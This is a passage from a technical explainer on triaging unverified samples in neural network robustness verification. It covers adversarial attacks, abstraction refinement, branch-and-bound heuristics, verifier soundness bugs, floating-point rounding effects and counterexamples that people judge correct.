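An attack that fails from one starting point may succeed from another. In the faulty two-unit network, the margin's gradient is zero for x above 0, so PGD never moves if it starts there. Every start in the left half of the region leads to a counterexample. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and ten random starts all fail only about 1 time in 1,000.

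Tjeng and colleagues describe the general case similarly. The chance that a single start succeeds equals the share of the region from which the search leads to a counterexample. If that share is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 restarts still have a 37% chance of finding none. On four MNIST networks, the team found that PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest counterexample was near the sample, but that its success rate fell sharply as this distance approached ε.

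Another kind of attack looks for the nearest counterexample at any distance, even outside the ε-ball. Marro and Lombardi ran seven such attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the best result for each input with the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. On average, the best result overestimated this distance by 2.04% to 4.65%. On networks like these, a sample whose nearest known counterexample lies at 1.5ε is probably robust, but one at 1.02ε could easily have a closer counterexample inside the ball. However, these figures are averages from networks small enough for the exact distance to be computed.

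### Using a spurious counterexample to improve the proof

A spurious candidate is an input at which the approximation is wrong. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from software verification, uses that input to decide which part of the approximation to improve. The verifier then runs again, and the loop repeats until it produces a proof or a confirmed counterexample, or the budget runs out.

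In the two-unit network with c = 0.2, all of the error at the spurious counterexample x = −0.2 comes from the second unit, and splitting that unit completed the proof.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) applies CEGAR to the network's structure. Suppose the output must stay below some limit. The paper's tool, NARv, builds a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, by merging neurons or replacing a neuron with a constant bound on its value. If the smaller network stays below the limit, so does the original. If the smaller network violates the limit at some input, NARv runs the original network on that input. If the original stays below the limit there, the counterexample is spurious, and NARv splits merged neurons or restores deleted ones until the smaller network no longer violates the limit at that input.

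In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5 for a certain input. Merging two neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them at its upper bound raises it only to 7. With an output limit of 10 (I chose this number arbitrarily, and any limit from 7 to 15 would do), only the merged network produces a spurious counterexample.

Liu and colleagues report that NARv cut verification time by up to 86.3% when it ran on top of the verifier Marabou, and by up to 78.0% on top of the verifier Planet.

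An older method uses the whole set of spurious points instead of a single one. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, the starting point is DeepPoly, a linear relaxation much like CROWN. One of the paper's examples is small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−1, 1], the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

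and the specification is y₂ − y₁ > 0. The refinement goes as follows:

1. The input to y₂ always lies between 0.5 and 4.5, so that unit is stable. The input to y₁ lies between −2 and 2, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1.
2. Substituting this line gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, which is −0.5 at its lowest. The proof fails.
3. Any real counterexample must lie where this bound is zero or less. Within the square, that leaves a small triangle, in which x₁ is at most 0, x₂ is at most −2/3, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/3 and 1.
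4. With this narrower range, the upper line for y₁ becomes 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and the bound rises to 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25. Its lowest value is now 0.25.

The bound is positive in the only region where a counterexample could exist, so there is no counterexample. On larger networks, the method uses linear programming to find the narrower ranges and repeats the process up to a set number of times.

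Yang and colleagues tested the refined method on 50 MNIST images for each of four fully connected networks. DeepPoly alone verified 72 of the 200 cases and the refined method verified 127, so at least 55 of DeepPoly's 128 failures were due to its looseness. The average running time per image ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours across the networks. On one network, 15 images remained unverified after up to 5 rounds. Raising the limit to 20 rounds verified two more, and raising it to 50 verified no others. The method is incomplete, so the remaining 13 may or may not be robust.

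### Choosing where to branch

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, bring the same idea into branch and bound. Their method, DRG-BaB, takes the lowest point of the linear bound on each open branch and runs the real model on it. If the candidate is spurious, the method uses it to choose which unit to split next. Each unstable unit gets the score

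score = |A| × (upper line − real ReLU output, both at the candidate)

where A is the coefficient with which the unit's output enters the bound. Only units with a negative A count, because for those the bound uses the upper line, which stays fixed until a split. Where A is positive, the bound uses the lower line, whose slope α-CROWN can already adjust.

The better unit to split can be the one with the narrower range. In the paper's illustration, one unit's input ranges over [−2, 18] and another's over [−4, 4], with equal coefficients. At the candidate, the first unit's input is 8, and its upper line is 1 above its real output. The second unit's input is 0, and its upper line is 2 above its real output. Splitting the second unit removes the larger error, although its range is less than half as wide.

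Li and colleagues built this rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with two others, BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR estimates the benefit of each split from bounds the verifier has already computed, and FSB tries out promising splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time in seconds per instance.

| Benchmark | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
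| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB greatly reduced the number of branches but reduced time only modestly, and on two of the four benchmarks it did worse than BaBSR on average. A few very hard instances seem to account for the worse average on Wide, since DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the instances in that benchmark. FSB had the lowest mean time on three benchmarks. The share of timeouts matters more for triage, and it hardly changed. Compared with BaBSR, it rose from 3% to 4% on Wide, fell from 5% to 4% on Base and stayed the same on the other two.

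It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the counterexample itself. The full method of Li and colleagues averaged 8 branches on the Deep network and 52,884 on the Wide network. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the region instead of at the candidate raised these averages to 11 and 79,847. Ignoring the lower lines mattered more on Deep, where counting errors in both lines raised the average from 9 branches to 976 on the instances that both versions solved.

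*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva, a tool that first visits the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks branches by how negative their bounds are and how many splits led to them. Each split removes some approximation, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation.

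### How the gap divided on networks with exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how many unverified samples have real counterexamples. They took networks for which PGD had given a lower bound on the error and earlier verifiers had given an upper bound, and ran their exact method on the full test set with a limit of 1,200 seconds per sample. The method found a counterexample for every sample that PGD had broken, and for some that PGD had not.

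In the table, "missed by PGD" is the error that the exact method confirmed minus the PGD error, so it consists of real weaknesses. "Looseness" is the share of samples that the exact method proved but the earlier bound did not. "Open" is the share that remained undecided. The last three columns are calculated from the published errors and are in percentage points.

| Network and training | ε | PGD error | Exact error | Earlier upper bound | Missed by PGD | Looseness | Open |
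|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 | 1.44 | 0 |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 | 0 |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 | 9.24 | 0 |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 | 13.51 | 0 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 0.71 | 5.67 | 0 |
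| MNIST, large CNN, certified | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% | 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, large CNN, certified | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% | 4.42 | 17.79 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% | 2.85 | 3.96 | 16.45 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN, certified | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% | 1.61 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, certified | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

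(An eleventh network, a small CNN with adversarial training, had no earlier upper bound. PGD broke 4.10% of its samples, and the exact method put the error between 4.21% and 7.21%.)

In the first five rows, where the exact method decided every sample, the verifier's looseness accounted for 58% to 89% of the gap. Real weaknesses made up the rest, which was 16% of the gap for the small CNN trained for ε = 0.1 and 42% for the one trained for ε = 0.4. A developer who treated the whole gap as weakness would have been wrong about roughly five in six of the samples in it on the first network. On the second, a developer who blamed the verifier for the whole gap would have overlooked real counterexamples for 976 of the 10,000 samples.

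These proportions are specific to the attacks and verifiers of 2017 and 2018. A stronger attack would have found some of the missed counterexamples, and a tighter relaxation would have proved some of the loose cases. The networks were also small, although the residual network had 107,496 units. The broader finding is that every network in the table had both missed counterexamples and loose cases, in proportions that nobody could have worked out from the PGD error and the earlier bound.

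### Searching where gradient attacks fail

For some samples, the attacks find no counterexample and the verifier can't prove that none exists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed BaB-Attack for these cases in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. It searches over the on and off states of the ReLUs instead of moving through the input space.

In the faulty two-unit network, a gradient attack that starts at x = 0.5 stays there because the margin is flat. A search over ReLU states can instead fix both units as off. This restricts x to −0.2 or below, where the margin is always −0.1, so any input in that range is a counterexample. In larger networks, fixing states also makes the model closer to linear, so bounds become a better guide to where the margin is low.

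Exact solvers such as the one Tjeng and colleagues used can search over states too, but they are slow on large networks. BaB-Attack uses branch and bound, with bounds computed on GPUs. Because it is designed to find a counterexample, it can concentrate on promising branches without having to rule out the others.

Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, describe instances that no verifier could prove and that withstood both AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. Zhang and colleagues' method, BaB-Attack, found counterexamples where these input-space attacks had failed, and did so more often and more efficiently than attacks based on off-the-shelf exact solvers. A sample can therefore withstand 500 restarts of a long attack and still have a counterexample. The researchers picked these instances for their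 difficulty, so the result doesn't indicate how common such counterexamples are among undecided samples in general. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, so it is easy to add to step 4 or step 6 of the procedure.

### Spending the budget

The later steps can cost thousands of times as much as the early ones, so it pays to keep samples out of them. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run verifiers from cheapest to most expensive and stop at the first proof. If N samples enter the cascade, the first verifier proves n₁ of them and the second proves n₂ more, the total cost is

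N·T₁ + (N − n₁)·T₂ + (N − n₁ − n₂)·T₃ + …

where each T is a verifier's average time per sample. Because one sound proof is enough, the cascade verifies at least as many samples as any of its members alone. It can verify more: in one of their MNIST experiments, a linear relaxation proved 14% of the samples and a semidefinite one, which is tighter but often failed to converge, proved 22%. Together they proved 36%.

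The main experiments used two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1. The first was trained with a semidefinite method and the second with a method based on the linear relaxation. The table combines the published proof rates with PGD's success rates.

| | Semidefinite training | Linear training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation proves | 42% | 82% |
| Only the semidefinite relaxation proves | 46% | 6% |
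| PGD falsifies | 10% | 12% |
| Undecided | 2% | 0% |
| Minutes per sample, semidefinite only | 329 | 329 |
| Minutes per sample, cascade | 191 | 59 |
| Minutes per sample, cascade with PGD before the semidefinite step | 158 | 20 |

The last row is calculated from the running-time formula, which ignores the short time taken by PGD and the linear relaxation. Putting the attack before the slow verifier would have saved a further 17% of the time on the first network and two thirds on the second, because no verifier can prove a sample that PGD has already falsified. Maleki and Adibi instead cut the cascade's times to 111 and 35 minutes by adding the semidefinite constraints in stages and skipping stages that barely improved the bound.

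The table also shows that the meaning of a failed proof depends on how well the verifier matches the training. Of the samples that the linear relaxation failed to prove, 79% were robust on the first network, compared with 33% on the second, whose training had used such a relaxation. The published algorithm classifies an input as non-robust if every verifier in the cascade fails, which makes this rule unsuitable for guiding retraining. The 2% of samples left over after the cascade on the first network belong in the undecided group.

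A cascade can also operate inside a single verifier. Tjeng and colleagues first bounded each unit with interval arithmetic, then used slower linear programming only for units that still looked unstable. On one network, this cut the average time per sample from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds without weakening the final result.

The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* had a limit of 1,800 seconds per sample but stopped sooner if a timeout looked likely. Stopping early leaves the sample undecided but frees time for samples that are more likely to be resolved. To compare models before and after retraining, a developer has to keep the time limits and stopping rules the same. Otherwise, the number of undecided samples may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

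### What a timeout reveals

Whether a problem times out depends heavily on the tool. In the experiments with Oliva, α,β-CROWN left 383 of 690 problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, and the greedy version of Oliva solved 255 of those. α,β-CROWN solved 23 problems that Oliva did not. The experiments ran on an eight-core processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, so hardware probably accounts for some of the difference.

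Whether a sample is left undecided can depend on the solver the verifier uses. Tjeng and colleagues ran their method on one MNIST network with three solvers. The commercial solver Gurobi decided every sample, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK left 0.52% and 3.80% undecided. With GLPK, the method found fewer counterexamples than PGD. Greater precision does not guarantee an answer either. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the exact method timed out on 1,645 samples, including 372 that an earlier incomplete verifier had already proved.

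Timeouts may include more robust samples than faulty ones, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but must close every branch to complete a proof. Running an attack first raises the share of robust samples further by removing those with easy counterexamples. But both effects vary with the network and the tools, and the samples that BaB-Attack falsified had already been through strong attacks and several verifiers, so a timeout alone is not enough to label a sample robust or faulty.

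The record from step 8 is more informative. The true lowest margin lies between the best lower bound and the lowest margin found. In the two-unit network with c = 0.2, α-CROWN and an attack would place it between −0.2 and 0.2, and a single split would show that it is exactly 0.2. If a sample stays undecided, it helps to store the input with the lowest margin as a starting point for later attacks. The distance to the nearest known counterexample outside the region is also worth recording, as are the verifier, settings and time limit. If the verifier can save its open branches, a later run can start from those, since any remaining counterexample must lie in one of them.

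## Can the attack or the verifier itself be wrong?

Triage labels are only as reliable as the attack and verifier that produce them. An attack can miss a counterexample, which leaves a faulty sample undecided. A verifier can report a proof of a false specification, so the faulty sample counts as verified and retraining skips it. A counterexample can also violate the specification on one machine but satisfy it on another.

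Missed counterexamples and false proofs are hard to study on ordinary networks because nobody knows the right answer for a sample that no tool can decide. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool had a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues write that the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

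### Counterexamples that strong attacks missed

To get samples with a known answer, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to be wrong at points picked in advance. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 small networks of nine designs. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each and gave them random labels. For ten of these samples, they picked a random point near a corner of the region, where every coordinate differs from the sample's by 98% to 100% of ε, and gave it the wrong label.

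The training loss is the sum of two terms. One pushes each planted point into the wrong class, but the push ends once the wrong class's score is 0.01 ahead. An ordinary loss would keep widening the lead, and a wide lead makes the point easier for an attack to find. The other term is adversarial training on all 20 samples:

L_adv = average over samples i, and over all δ in Wᵢ, of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

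Wᵢ contains the perturbations that PGD found for sample i in the last 300 passes over the data. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the newest perturbation, failed here because the two terms conflict, and fixing the network at one perturbation often made it fail at earlier ones.

After training, all 260 planted points were real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each sample with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded every sample on which an attack succeeded. This left 206, so both attacks failed on 79% of the samples known to have counterexamples.

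The planted points are hard to find because they lie extremely close to the decision boundary. On one network with ε = 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026. On a transformer with ε = 0.2 it was about 0.00073. The first of these networks has 25 inputs, and in 25 dimensions a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the region. (The real pockets may stretch further in some directions.)

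These networks were built to hide counterexamples, so the 79% doesn't estimate how often counterexamples are hidden in ordinary networks. Hiding them also took some effort. In tests on one of the designs, no planted point stayed hidden when training used only the newest perturbation, and at most 1.2 out of ten did on average without the 0.01 cap. When training used earlier perturbations too and kept the cap, between 5.8 and 10 stayed hidden. The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues are a better guide to ordinary networks, where PGD missed counterexamples for between 0.1% and 10% of their test samples.

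### Proofs of false specifications

Any proof that a verifier reports for one of the 206 samples is false. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, on these samples with a limit of 100 seconds per sample. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting on unit states and the second is for splitting the input region.

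| Networks | Faulty samples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU networks (16) | 137 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With average pooling (4) | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With tanh units (2) | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With sigmoid units (2) | 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (2) | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 | unsupported | unsupported |

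α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks for the same reason. An average-pooling layer slides a small window over an image and replaces the values in the window with their mean. The window has a width, and it moves by a fixed number of pixels at each step. Both verifiers compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the step always equals the width. In the test networks the two differed, so the library bounded a layer that was not in the network, and did so without any warning. A developer who had used NeuralSAT to check α,β-CROWN would have seen two verifiers agree on a false proof. The library's developers have since fixed the bug with the help of the test cases.

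The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown. Its developers suspect the way the tool interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

The false proofs all involve layers that verifiers have supported for less time, or tested less, than plain ReLU networks, and no verifier made an error on the 137 samples in the first row. That is reassuring, but the benchmark only detects fairly large errors, so a bug with a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. The first false proof appeared only after they shrank the verifier's input region and internal bounds by 26% to 50%, or made it discard 38% to 45% of branches at random.

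Troxell and colleagues found a different kind of bug while testing their generator of instances with known answers. A specification for a ten-class classifier is false if any of the nine wrong classes can win somewhere in the region, so a verifier must rule out all nine before reporting a proof. In one step of the faulty tool, the result for the last class overwrote the earlier ones. If the model could mistake a 3 for an 8 but never for a 9, and the 9 came last, the tool would wrongly report a proof.

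The bug appeared when Troxell and colleagues made the region slightly larger than the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, so that every specification was false. The paper doesn't name the verifier, whose developers have fixed the bug. Instances that are all robust, like the 225 in the main study, can't expose this kind of bug, because a proof is always the right answer for them.

### How rounding changes the answer

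The other source of error is arithmetic. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), only even whole numbers are available in this format, so 2²⁴ + 1 gets rounded back to 2²⁴. Now suppose that a model computes its margin at some input as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5

The exact margin is 0.5, so the prediction is correct. A machine that adds from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and wrongly gets −0.5, while a machine that cancels the two large numbers first gets 0.5. If all the signs were reversed, the exact margin would be −0.5, but a verifier adding from left to right would calculate +0.5 and report a false proof.

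*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like this to distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the model as a mathematical function on real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the program as it actually runs. Practical soundness is harder to achieve because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same input can produce different outputs.

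The numbers inside a trained network are rarely as large as 2²⁴, but rounding also affects ordinary values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. Mathematically, SoftSign never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. The program therefore violates a specification that the function never decreases, even though the mathematical function satisfies it.

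The drop is only about 0.00000006, which changes nothing for most samples. It matters when the margin is equally small, and both attacks and verifiers often handle inputs whose margin is close to zero.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that replaying the same counterexample on different hardware could give different outputs. Some counterexamples that violated the specification during verification did not violate it on the organisers' machine. The organisers had not come across this in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the specification with no tolerance when replayed, and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

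| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The counts include missing counterexamples. The tolerance added 433 incorrect results, 382 of them from SobolBox. For every tool, the increase equals the number of proofs for which it lost credit, because accepting more counterexamples means rejecting the proofs that contradict them. The change also made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking.

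Both rules can be wrong. If the lowest margin in a region is +0.0000005, the specification holds, but the tolerant rule can still accept a counterexample to it. The strict rule can reject an input that produces an error on the machine where the model will run.

Manino and colleagues ran into the same problem when they translated older competition networks into C. The competition's file format, ONNX, doesn't specify the order of additions. For two of the 208 instances with a known counterexample, none of the known counterexamples still violated the specification in the translated program, although the competition's tools had supplied five for one instance and six for the other. So about 1% of these verdicts depended on the implementation.

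False counterexamples also appear when the region being checked stops just short of a real counterexample. When Troxell and colleagues set ε to 0.999 times the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, several verifiers reported a violation that doesn't exist. The exact distance comes from a mixed-integer solver, so rounding could also affect the researchers' labels this close to the boundary.

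### Certificates that rounding breaks

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, measured how often rounding leads to false proofs. They moved each test image towards the decision boundary in tiny steps until the prediction flipped, then recorded the straight-line distance from the original image, rather than the largest change to any pixel. They then asked a verifier to prove the specification for a region of exactly that radius. The flipped image lies on the edge of this region, so a correct verifier should never report a proof.

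On an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden units, a mixed-integer solver reported a proof for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%. The rate was 61% on a second network, constrained to have only positive weights in its hidden layers. β-CROWN reported a proof for 53 of 2,078 images, or 2.6%, on a very small network that distinguishes zeros from ones.

These rates describe the worst possible place to ask for a proof. They also partly reflect rounding in the measured distance, so in exact arithmetic the flipped image could lie just outside the region. Jin and colleagues ruled that out only for linear classifiers. On random linear classifiers, their attack succeeded about 50% of the time with the ordinary distance and about 5% when they required the exact distance to lie within the certified radius. A proof that is wrong only at the outermost edge of the region does little harm in retraining, but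 it matters more where an adversary can choose the input.

Szász and colleagues showed that an adversary could exploit this by building networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of additions on the machine running it. Such a network behaves normally in most environments but can change its predictions arbitrarily in a specific one. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly. This kind of backdoor is less of a risk for developers who train their own models than for those who verify a network supplied by someone else.

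### Estimating the share of a region that fails

Another way to check a region is to draw random inputs from it and count the errors. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call the share of inputs in the region that violate the specification its adversarial density. Their tool, PROVERO, decides whether this share p is below a chosen threshold θ. The user also sets a precision η and a permitted probability of error δ:

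- if p ≤ θ, the tool answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ
- if p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is possible.

The simplest method estimates p directly and needs more than 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 55 million runs of the model. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 1,083 GPU hours for a 152-layer network. PROVERO instead tests a series of easier hypotheses and can handle large networks within an hour.

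If a share p of inputs violates the property, n independent samples will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a million samples with no violations, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.000003.

Such an estimate has some advantages over a proof. It only requires running the model, so it works on networks that no verifier can handle. It also describes the deployed program, including its arithmetic, and verifier bugs can't affect it. For a falsified sample, it shows how widespread the fault is. In the faulty two-unit network from the earlier sections, 45% of the region violates the specification, and a handful of random points would reveal this.

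But even if errors fill only a small share of the region, that share can contain a counterexample, and an attack does not choose its inputs at random. The pockets in SoundnessBench are an extreme case, with a share of 10⁻⁸², so no feasible number of random samples would land in one. An undecided sample therefore remains undecided even if it passes a million random tests. Baluta and colleagues also describe a pair of classifiers where the first has a more distant nearest counterexample than the second but makes errors in a larger part of the region. Still, they found that a measure based on density correlates strongly with the distances that attacks find, so it can help to compare models.

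### Replaying counterexamples in the deployed arithmetic

The easiest safeguard is to run each counterexample through the program that will be deployed, with the same number format, libraries and hardware. If the hardware adds numbers in a varying order, this takes several runs. If the model fails on the counterexample every time, the deployed model has a fault. If the result changes from run to run, the margin at that input is within rounding error of zero, and it makes sense to record the sample separately from the clear failures. It also helps to store the size of the violation, because a margin of −2 will stay negative on a different machine, but one of −0.0000001 may not.

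Attacks can run on the deployed program from the start, so they can find errors caused only by rounding, which a verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic would rule out. Replaying inputs on the program can't confirm a proof, however, because a proof covers inputs that nobody has run.

In principle, a developer could verify the program instead of the mathematical model. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C code on 912 small neural network programs with known answers. With 900 seconds per program, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. CBMC gave the most answers, 371 correct and 121 wrong, and all the wrong ones were false alarms. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC had the most correct answers, with 162. The largest category has 296 checks on reinforcement learning networks with layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC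 solved 80 of them, and the other tools solved none.

These figures are for the tools' 2024 versions. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Verifying the deployed code is therefore not yet practical for networks of useful size.

### Adding a safety margin

A developer can also require the verifier's lower bound to exceed a small positive number instead of zero, or verify a slightly larger region than necessary. Either step protects against ordinary rounding errors, but no fixed margin is safe for every model, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations and with the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier that still had a counterexample within the certified radius after they reduced that radius by 0.1.

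Their alternative is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up after every operation, so the safety margin adjusts to the calculation. With this method, their attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded. They didn't test it on neural networks.

Szász and colleagues also point out that interval arithmetic encloses the exact result, but is only certain to enclose the deployed program's result if the verifier knows which order of operations produces the extremes. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound, as a way to make practically sound verification possible.

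Safety margins don't protect against software bugs. With the average-pooling bug, the verifier's bound was for a different layer, so it could have been wrong by any amount.

### Running a second verifier

A second verifier can catch such bugs if it shares no code with the first, including libraries. In the average-pooling case, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from separate universities but both relied on auto_LiRPA. PyRAT was independent enough to avoid the error. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also both need Gurobi, at least for certain benchmarks.

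Checking with a second verifier also failed to help on the average-pooling networks, where Zhou and colleagues had included 40 samples without planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for up to 75% of these samples, and the researchers consider those proofs likely to be unsound, but PyRAT and Marabou proved none. A second verifier can show that a proof is wrong by returning a counterexample, which can be confirmed by running the model on it, but a timeout neither confirms nor refutes the proof.

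Test problems with known answers can supplement a second verifier, especially before a developer trusts a tool with an unfamiliar type of layer. The set should include both true and false specifications. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP, for example, turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks that have a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Manino and colleagues report that a faulty algorithm in ESBMC went unnoticed until they released the first version of their benchmark and could see the wrong answers. On the current version, the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero after the developers focused on floating-point programs.

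### Proofs that another program can check

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the proof is the tree of splits together with a bound for each final branch. The checker only needs to confirm that the final branches cover the whole region and that each bound is valid and positive, which requires no search.

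In the two-unit network with c = 0.2, the proof is a split at x = 0, with a bound of 0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right. A reader can check this in a minute without knowing how the verifier chose the split. For a classifier with many classes, the checker would also require a bound for every wrong class, which would have exposed the bug that Troxell and colleagues found.

Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that the method is tied to a specific base verifier and can't test most others. Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, but in the 2025 competition a tool could still report a property as proved without giving any evidence.

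A checker can use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof. The proof still applies only to the mathematical model, and the deployed program can behave differently. The checker also needs its own correct description of every layer. If it had taken its definition of average pooling from auto_LiRPA, it would have accepted the false proofs.

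## Is every confirmed counterexample a fault in the model?

A counterexample can be reproduced on every run of the deployed program without revealing a fault in the model. A robustness specification treats every image within ε of a handwritten 0 as a 0. If the permitted changes produce an image that people read as a 6, a model that answers 6 violates the specification but is right. The error is then in the specification, and retraining on that image with the label 0 would teach the model to misclassify it.

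### How often people agree with the model

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, tried to measure how often this happens. Their definitions use an oracle O, a stand-in for a domain expert, which gives each image a set of one or more acceptable labels. If N(x′) is the model's prediction for a counterexample x′, then x′ is

- a true positive if N(x′) is not in O(x′)
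- a false positive if N(x′) is in O(x′)

In one of their examples, α,β-CROWN starts from an image labelled 0 and returns a counterexample that the network classifies as 6. The counterexample does look like a 6, so the researchers count it as a false positive. The perturbation probably didn't change the digit by itself, because they describe the original as resembling both digits, and the radii in their MNIST experiments (0.03 and 0.05) let each pixel change by at most 5% of its range.

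Labelling thousands of counterexamples by hand is impractical, so Afzal and colleagues mostly used other classifiers as the oracle. They counted a label as acceptable if at least 3 of 9 classifiers chose it for MNIST, or at least 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10. By this measure, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. They then checked the results by hand for one network per dataset.

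| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, also false positives by hand | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the classifiers missed | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which doesn't match its counts. Most of the counterexamples were real faults. But the classifiers missed more than half of the false positives that the hand check found, so they are a poor substitute for checking by hand.

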